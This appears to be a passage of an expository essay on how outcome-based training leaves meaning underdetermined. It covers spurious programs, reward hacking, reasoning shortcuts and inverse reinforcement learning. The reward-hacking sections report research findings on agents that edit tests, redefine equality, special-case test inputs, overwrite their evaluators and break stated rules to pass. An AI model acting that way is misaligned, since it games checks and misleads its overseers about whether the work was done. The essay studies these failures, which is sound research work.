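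With the last row included, the two rewards are hackable, because a parser that is right half the time earns less than one that always goes by race time but serves the purpose better. This is a case of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a learner may choose at random among its actions, the only proxies safe from such reversals are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally.

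With two questions, a parser that interprets neither correctly can get more reward than one that interprets one correctly, even without randomness. Suppose one parser produces the correct program for the first question and fails on the second, while another produces a spurious program for each. The first parser gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 2.

Hackability is therefore a property of a pair of rewards, and nearly every imperfect reward has it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, and say that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition shows that training on answers leaves room for hacking, but it doesn't identify which programs are hacks.

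### A solved puzzle and an edited test

The puzzle system that solved 34% of its puzzles without seeing the tutorials is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the true reward, and that depends on what the puzzles are for. If the purpose is to empty the grid, the system did what its designers wanted. If the purpose is to follow the tutorial, a system that reads every instruction but gets the last move wrong would serve that purpose better but earn less reward.

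An agent that edits its tests is the clearest case of reward hacking. Suppose an agent earns 1 when its code passes, and an honest agent writes working code 70% of the time. An agent that rewrites the tests to accept anything earns 1 every time but never delivers working code, so it gets more reward than the honest agent while doing the task worse.

If a test is wrong, the reversal appears on a single task, because the correct code fails and the edited test passes. The same problem arises in parsing when the gold query is wrong, as when BIRD's annotators forgot to remove duplicates. A spurious program and the correct one earn the same reward only if the recorded answer is right.

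### The case for treating them alike

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an agent hacks its reward when it obtains it in an effective but unintended way. It describes two overlapping kinds of failure. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent follows it to a result nobody wanted. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the agent avoid the task. The program that goes by race time exploits a scoring rule that checks only the answer, while the agent that edits the test exploits access it should not have had.

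Researchers often treat *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a separate problem from reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise the interference.

Training also treats both the same way. Gupta and Joshi note that group-relative training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, rightly or wrongly. In one experiment in their synthesis, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models placed in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

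On this view, a parser that produces a spurious program and a model that overwrites its evaluator differ mainly in what they are able to do. The parser's formal language can only read the table and has no operation for changing the recorded answer, so the parser couldn't tamper with its reward even if training would have favoured tampering.

### What happens when the world changes

The argument for separating spurious programs from reward hacking is that they succeed for different reasons. The program that goes by race time succeeds because of a coincidence in one table, and it gets no reward if the two winning rows swap their events and times.

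By comparison, a program that returns a special object, written to count as equal to everything, instead of a number passes any test that compares the output with an expected value, whatever the task. Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a generic opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". New questions would not have exposed the problem, because the phrase had nothing to do with any particular question.

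Suppose a spurious reading gives the right answer on one table in ten, and a trick aimed at the checker works every time. On a single table where the reading happens to give the right answer, both earn a reward of 1. Over a hundred different tables, the reading averages 0.1 and the trick still averages 1.

How widely a shortcut works is a matter of degree, and it doesn't tell us whether the shortcut is aimed at the checker. The program that returns the first row of a medal table is spurious, but it succeeds on every table ranked by medals. Code that fails as soon as the input changes can still plainly be a hack, if it recognises one particular test input and returns the expected output.

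A hack may also depend on the model's internal representation of what the checker will accept. The older parsers could succeed without one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this. A model could learn the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" without representing why the habit is rewarded, much as a parser learns a spurious program.

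### Tests that contradict the instructions

An ordinary test suite can't show how often a model exploits it, because sound solutions pass too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests so that sound solutions fail. It takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, whose tasks are repairs to real software projects, and uses a language model to make the tests contradict the written description. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong, such as 3 where the right count is 2. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input.

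A correct solution fails the altered tests, so an agent that passes them has almost always broken its instructions. An honest bug could produce the one wrong value the tests expect and get everything else right, but this is very unlikely. For SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded altered tests that passed with the original solution or with no change to the code.

The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 49% of the conflicting tasks for o3 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

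They used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value it expected.
- They kept a count of calls, so that the same input could give different outputs.
- They redefined equality.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of theirs.

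Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, strict instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Instructions made less difference on SWE-bench, where looser ones raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting agents flag a task for a person and stop working on it cut GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated passes, but agents then did worse on the original, possible tasks.

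These rates don't show what the agent intended. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so an agent that passed the tests may have guessed that they were what the user cared about. The fall to 1% fits this explanation. The SWE-bench results fit it less well, because GPT-5 passed more than half of the conflicting tasks there under strict instructions. Even there, an agent that edits a test might be trying to repair an obvious mistake, which disobeys the instructions but isn't the same as trying to deceive the grader. Redefining equality is harder to excuse, since it makes sense only as a way to get past a comparison.

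### How often do newer models cheat?

Rates of reward hacking from 2026 vary with the task and the detection method. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which scripts graded 13 frontier models' work with software tools, and the share of exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, found a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

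The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. A language model reads the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, and marks violations. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some violations. NIST, the US standards agency, also reviewed agents' records. People confirmed every case of successful cheating it reports, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others.

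According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity exercises and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. A parser that produces a spurious program, by contrast, has no representation of a rule that it is breaking. But breaking a rule it had recognised doesn't show that a model was aiming for a high score. It may have been trying to finish the task and treated the rule as an obstacle.

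### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is difficult to observe whether a model aims at its grader, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want. Pasupat and Liang altered tables to make programs disagree. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead altered the model's beliefs so that it believed the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

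They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature of the code and the developers prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs with the feature, the measure is

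gap = R(grader for, developers against) − R(grader against, developers for)

A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. The researchers converted the shares to log-odds before subtracting, so that changes in shares already close to 0 or 1 would still show up.

The two sets of preferences have to conflict. In early trials, documents about only one party's wishes didn't work because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same. The researchers used documents rather than prompt instructions because a model might recognise an instruction as a test.

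They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The gaps between users, developers and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

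A further experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

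In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader. The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about completing the task did not make it dishonest. The rate fell strikingly, to 9%, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that leadership preferred completion.

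Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average gap in the grader's favour on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This suggests that hacking and reward-seeking are connected, though Kimi K2.5's much smaller gap shows that a model can learn to hack without becoming very sensitive to its grader.

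The experiments show that a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour, which a cheating rate alone can't show. They don't show why the model responds to those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues count a model as equally reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal. The researchers also could not rule out that the documents made one party more salient than the other. The versions of o3 they tested were not the one that OpenAI released.

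*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and found no such increase. Training on checked outcomes apparently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and the two results don't show which features of o3's training produced it.

### What varied training removes and what it favours

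Training in varied environments makes it harder for coincidental successes to accumulate rewards, but it may encourage strategies aimed at the checker. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts that can each earn one reward. If the attempts are split equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one can earn up to 1,000 rewards. With 1,000 environments, it can earn only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn all 10,000 in both cases. Guu and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they expected correct readings to outweigh accidents, but it applies equally to a strategy of working out what the grader rewards.

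*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for this kind of selection. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training methods. It concerns how often a trait appears, so it can help explain why a trait spreads but doesn't show whether the model intends to obtain reward.

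*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. A toy model can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real training run.

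Doing what the user asked also works in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour a model that tries to satisfy the checker over one that does as asked, but the checker's errors do. If the checker rejects honest solutions on 5% of tasks, a model that always does as asked earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that correctly predicts the checker can earn 1. Better checkers would shrink this advantage. Where the checker is right, both models produce the same work and earn the same reward, so adding more tables or tasks of that kind doesn't favour either.

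## How much can outcomes alone reveal about what a speaker meant?

Outcomes can reveal what a speaker meant only if different meanings lead to different outcomes during training. If two interpretations of a language give the same result in every training case, the outcomes cannot show which is correct, even though the two may give different results in a new world.

### The argument and its premises

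The argument has two premises. One is that the training signal depends only on the outcome, so programs that give the same result in a world get the same signal there. The other is that two interpretations, A and B, give the same result in every training case. It follows that the recorded outcomes are equally probable whichever interpretation is right. In terms of probabilities,

P(A | outcomes) / P(B | outcomes) = P(A) / P(B) × P(outcomes | A) / P(outcomes | B)

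and the last ratio is 1. A learner that starts out thinking A three times as likely as B should still think so after a million examples. If a learner ends up preferring A, the preference must come from what it believed beforehand, from the formal language its programs are written in, or from the order in which it searches.

A parser's designers choose whether it learns from outcomes alone. They can train it on answers or on whether it succeeded, or they can give it full demonstrations, which also show the steps that led to the outcome.

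The premise that A and B always agree is easy to satisfy for a single sentence, as the program that goes by race time shows. It is much harder to satisfy for a whole language, because a rival interpretation has to succeed on every training sentence that uses the same words, and only a few can.

A learner can still have good reason to prefer one meaning over another. A pretrained language model prefers the usual meaning of "last" because it was trained on millions of sentences containing the word. How people use a word is good evidence of what a speaker meant, but that evidence doesn't come from outcomes. A preference for short programs, however, may have nothing to do with the speaker.

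### Two lamps

Suppose a speaker commands two lamps with two words, such as "on, off", where the first word is for the left lamp and the second for the right. The learner sets the lamps and is told only whether they were right to match or to differ. A learner that swaps the meanings of "on" and "off" always succeeds:

| Command | Correct learner | Learner that swaps the words | Correct relation |
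|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | both lit | both dark | match |
| on, off | left lit, right dark | left dark, right lit | differ |
| off, on | left dark, right lit | left lit, right dark | differ |
| off, off | both dark | both lit | match |

More commands of this kind can't reveal the swap, because the learner makes two mistakes each time and they cancel out. A single trial with one lamp reveals it, because the lamp stays dark when the speaker says "on", with no second mistake to cancel the first.

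*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem with the same structure, in which a network sees two binary digits and is told only whether they differ. Its counts also apply to the lamps. A learner that treats each two-word command as a unit can assign any of four lamp settings to each of four commands, which gives 4⁴ = 256 interpretations. Two settings are acceptable for each command, so 2⁴ = 16 interpretations always succeed, and 15 of them are wrong. If the learner has to interpret each word separately, only the correct interpretation and the swap always succeed.

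Building the meaning of a command from the meanings of its words therefore removes 14 of the 15 wrong interpretations without any new data. It also makes the trial with one lamp more useful, because the learner can apply the result to every command containing "on". A learner that memorises whole commands would learn only about a new, one-word command from that trial.

### Adding numerals

Outcomes can reveal more when the signal is the sum of two numerals the speaker says. Marconato and colleagues give an example with images of digits, which works the same way with words. The learner is told that "four five" makes 9 and "three two" makes 5. If each word can stand for any digit from 0 to 9, ten pairs of digits make 9 and six make 5, so 60 interpretations fit. In one of them, "four" means 3, "five" means 6, "three" means 1 and "two" means 4.

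Two more examples rule out all the wrong interpretations. If "five five" makes 10, "five" must mean 5, so "four" must mean 4. If "five three" makes 8, "three" must mean 3, so "two" must mean 2.

A learner that sees all pairs can work out every numeral from the pair in which it occurs twice. Mistakes can cancel in a sum too, if one number is too high and the other too low, but not when a word is repeated, because both mistakes then go in the same direction. Pairs of different words can also be enough. If a + b = 5, a + c = 6 and b + c = 7, then a = (5 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 2.

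### When can a learner recover hidden labels?

In *partial-label learning*, each training example comes with a set of possible labels, one of which is right. Cabannes (2021), in *Disambiguation of weak supervision with exponential convergence rates*, gives the example of a photograph of a caracal, a wild cat, labelled only "feline". Cabannes calls the problem ill-posed because different assignments of exact labels fit the same sets. The remedy is to prefer the assignment in which the input determines the label as closely as possible. This preference comes from outside the data, as expected from the underdetermination argument.

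The sets alone are sometimes enough to identify the right labels. In 2011, Cour and colleagues proposed a measure called the *ambiguity degree*, which is the highest probability with which any particular wrong label accompanies the right one. In 2014, Liu and Dietterich proved that a learner can recover the right labels if this probability is below 1 and the right labelling is among those the learner can represent. If a wrong label accompanies the right one in 90% of cases, independently each time, its chance of appearing in all of 50 examples is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The learner can't rule out a wrong label this way if it always accompanies the right one. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (2020) treats such sets as one case of the wider problem of learning from any signal related to the right label.

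Neither the lamps nor the numerals meet this condition. Two dark lamps are an acceptable response whenever two lit ones are, and a total of 9 allows 3 and 6 as well as 4 and 5. Some other condition must explain why the numerals are learnable and the lamp words are not.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, supplied one. Let σ be the known rule that turns M hidden labels into an outcome, such as adding two numbers. The rule is *M-unambiguous* if, for any two different labels y and y′,

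σ(y, y, …, y) ≠ σ(y′, y′, …, y′)

The condition uses repeated labels because the least informative training set repeats a single item. If the learner hears only "four four" and misreads "four", it can notice the mistake only if the misreading changes the outcome. Addition meets the condition because 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 differ, but the lamp rule does not, because "on, on" and "off, off" both require matching lamps.

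Wang and colleagues proved that if the rule is M-unambiguous and the learner interprets every item in the same way, then as the outcome error gets small,

error on hidden labels ≤ constant × (error on outcomes)^(1/M)

With two labels per example, halving this limit on the hidden error requires cutting the outcome error to a quarter. Addition has a tighter limit, with the hidden error at most proportional to the outcome error, because changing any one number changes the total. Multiplication is M-unambiguous but doesn't have this tighter limit, because when one number is zero, mistakes in the others don't change the product. If a rule is not M-unambiguous, a learner can get every hidden label wrong and still get every outcome right, like the learner that swaps "on" and "off".

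The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible set of training data, so a rule that fails it may still work on favourable data. Suppose the signal reported which lamp should be brighter, or that they should be equally bright. "On, on" and "off, off" would produce the same signal, so this rule also fails the condition. But a single "on, off" would expose the swap, because the wrong lamp would be brighter.

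### Counting reasoning shortcuts

A *reasoning shortcut* is the counterpart of a spurious program in systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. The network recognises concepts in an input, the rules turn them into a decision, and training checks only the decision. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. The network can classify pedestrians as red lights, and every decision will still be correct. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

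The spurious programs for tables usually came from coincidences in the data. This shortcut would remain even if the training set contained every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the stopping rule itself treats the two alike. In experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets.

They also showed how to count the interpretations that succeed:

number of successful interpretations = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

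Here g is the intended combination of concepts, α is a way the network could relabel it, and β is the rule that gives the decision. The bracket equals 1 if the relabelling never changes a decision in training. The formula always counts the intended interpretation, and any others it counts are shortcuts. For the lamps, it counts the 16 successful interpretations of two-word commands.

The formula suggests that designers can use a different rule, collect more varied combinations, or restrict the relabellings, as interpreting words separately did for the lamps. They can also change the training objective. For example, a network that has to reconstruct its input from its concepts can't give two different words the same meaning, but it can still swap their meanings.

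Adding a second task rules out more interpretations, but how many depends on the task. In the example with "four five" and "three two", requiring the learner to also say whether the first number is larger reduces the 60 interpretations to 15. Requiring the product instead leaves four, because swapping the meanings of "four" and "five" changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5, and the same is true of "three" and "two". The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues mistakenly states that the sum and product leave only the intended interpretation. Using all three tasks does achieve this.

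Checking for swaps is not always enough. Suppose a lamp cycles through red, green and blue, and the learner hears two colour words and is told only how many steps forward lead from the first colour to the second. Swapping red and green fails, because "red, green" would then take two steps instead of one. But if the learner takes "red" to mean green, "green" to mean blue and "blue" to mean red, all the distances stay the same. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that a set of rules can exclude every swap of two concepts and still allow longer rotations like this one. They wrote a program that searches for any alternative interpretation before training starts. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

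A shortcut can be harmless. If the car's only rule is to stop for pedestrians and red lights, confusing the two doesn't change any of its decisions. The confusion matters when the concepts are reused under another rule, or when someone asks why the car stopped.

### From behaviour to goals

The same problem arises when a learner tries to infer a person's goals from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) found that many reward functions usually do. The simplest example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero for everything. It makes every behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule it out. Ng and Russell suggest preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by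 the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward if another candidate gives a positive margin, but the preference again comes from the researchers, not the behaviour.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when such ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the thing the learner needs to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if

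f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

for all reward functions R and R′. In other words, every reward function that fits the data has to lead to the same result in use. Observing a person who always chooses all the best actions doesn't identify the reward, but it is enough to compute the best policy in the same environment.

A reward function that leads to the right behaviour in one environment may not do so in another. Suppose pressing a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 for the left door and 0 for the right, and another gives 0 for the left and 2 for the right. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under either function, so the same behaviour is best under both. In a new building where the button always opens the left door, pressing it is worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second. A person who could get 1.5 by doing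 something else should press the button only under the first function. Skalse and colleagues proved that for many kinds of data, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

Asking people to compare two courses of events can reveal things that watching them does not. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, which show only which option is better. If people choose wrongly more often when two options are close in value, their error rate also shows how far apart those values are. Inferring this gap requires a correct model of how people make mistakes and, in theory, unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. A trial with one lamp complements the two-lamp trials in the same way.

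### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a completely unfamiliar language. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, a collection of attached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at all of them.

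The linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit part by pointing to two places on the animal and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that, because the question relies on a translation of "same". A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part can take "same" to mean "part of the same animal as", and the speakers' answers will still fit. The two changes cancel out, as the swapped meanings of the lamp words do.

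According to the underdetermination argument, the data may not show which interpretation is right. Quine went further, holding that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no further fact about which one was right.

One reply is that words combine. A brown rabbit with a white tail has a white part but is not a white rabbit, so the speakers' use of "white gavagai" should help the linguist choose between "rabbit" and "rabbit part". Someone defending the odd translation can reinterpret "white" as well, but the new interpretation must also fit sentences about white clouds and white houses. Each new combination makes such compensating changes harder but doesn't prove that none can succeed. Even when the lamp words were interpreted separately, one wrong interpretation was not ruled out.

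Another reply is that people learn words across many situations. If a child hears "rabbit" once near a rabbit and a dog, and again near a rabbit and a tree, only the rabbit was there both times. Comparing situations eliminates meanings that accompany the right one by chance, which is how a low ambiguity degree helps in partial-label learning. It can't eliminate rabbit parts, because they are present whenever a rabbit is.

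For a machine that follows instructions, the difference between two interpretations may not matter if both lead to the same result. Given the instruction "Bring the gavagai", the machine brings the same animal whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit's attached parts. A mistaken interpretation affects users only if it leads to a different result from the correct one in some situation the machine will encounter.

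### Which problems can more outcomes solve?

It is easy to treat every doubt about meaning as a shortage of data, but four different problems can cause it:

| Problem | Example | Can more outcomes solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretations agree in every world | Lighting the left lamp first or the right lamp first | No, but there is usually no need |
| They agree only in the training worlds | Swapping "on" and "off" when training checks only whether the lamps match | Yes, if new cases make them disagree |
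| The sentence is ambiguous | "Turn on the left lamp", when the speaker faces the robot | Only if something in the context shows which meaning applies |
| The recorded outcome is wrong | Someone records a lit lamp as dark | Yes for random slips, no for shared mistakes |

Whether two programs agree in every world depends on what counts as the outcome. Switching off an old lamp before lighting a new one gives the same final state as the reverse order, but it leaves the room dark for a moment, which matters if the speaker is on the stairs. Telling the two programs apart requires recording more of what happens as they run, because their final states would match in every further example.

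When two interpretations agree only in training, more outcomes can help, but only if they come from trials where the interpretations lead to different results. One trial with a single lamp can distinguish them, which a million two-lamp trials can't do. To choose such a trial, a designer or learner needs to have thought of both interpretations. Even Pasupat and Liang's equivalence classes can contain programs that would give different results on a table nobody tried.

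Suppose 70% of speakers use "left" for their own left and 30% for the robot's. As outcomes accumulate, the learner's estimate of the first group's share gets closer to 70%, but its best guess about a new speaker is still wrong 30% of the time. Context can reduce this error. For example, if the learner knows who is speaking, and that speaker always means their own left, past outcomes will show what the speaker's next "left" means. Without such information, the learner has to ask what the speaker means, as it would with benchmark questions that could be about either tests or patients.

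A majority vote among annotators makes a wrong outcome less likely if their mistakes are independent. If each of three annotators is wrong 10% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. As with votes among queries, a majority vote doesn't help when the annotators share a mistake.

Ambiguity and annotation error can look identical in the data. If the same sentence in the same world has one outcome nine times and another once, the rare outcome may be an error, or the speaker may have meant something less common. A learner that guesses wrong will either discard a legitimate interpretation or learn a mistake. Showing the speaker both outcomes and asking which they wanted can distinguish the two cases.

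### What a question or a correction adds

Some questions are outcome tests that the learner has chosen. If a learner lights one lamp and asks whether it is "on", the answer is another outcome, and it is useful because the learner chose a case where the interpretations differ. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The learner knows only that the first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight orders fit. If the learner asks what the second symbol means and the answer is 1, the third must be 2, and two orders remain. Asking about the first symbol then leaves only one.

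In favourable cases like this one, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of interpretations. In the worst case, the learner may have to ask about every uncertain symbol. If it can't interpret symbols separately, the answers may not carry over to new combinations, and a person might have to label each one.

The learner also needs a way to choose its questions. Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains several networks to make the right decisions while encouraging them to use different concepts. In the driving example, the networks would differ on pedestrians and red lights, which the stopping rule treats alike, but match on green lights. A person can then label the concepts on which they differ. Groups of five to ten networks worked well in the experiments, and choosing questions this way required fewer labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single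 network. But the networks can also learn the same shortcut, and then comparing them won't reveal it.

A verbal correction, unlike another outcome, can identify which part of the sentence the learner misunderstood. Suppose a command contains three words with two possible meanings each, giving eight interpretations that all lead to different results. If the learner tries one and is told only that it failed, seven remain. If the speaker instead says "I meant my left, not yours", that settles one word and leaves four interpretations.

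Such a correction works because the speaker and the learner already share some language. A learner that has swapped "on" and "off" would also misunderstand "I said on, not off", so the speaker would have to show it a lit lamp. Speakers also don't always have an answer ready when the learner asks what they meant. Someone who asks for the youngest patient may never have considered that two patients could share a date of birth. If the learner asks which one to return, the speaker must decide then, and the answer does not reveal what the original request meant.
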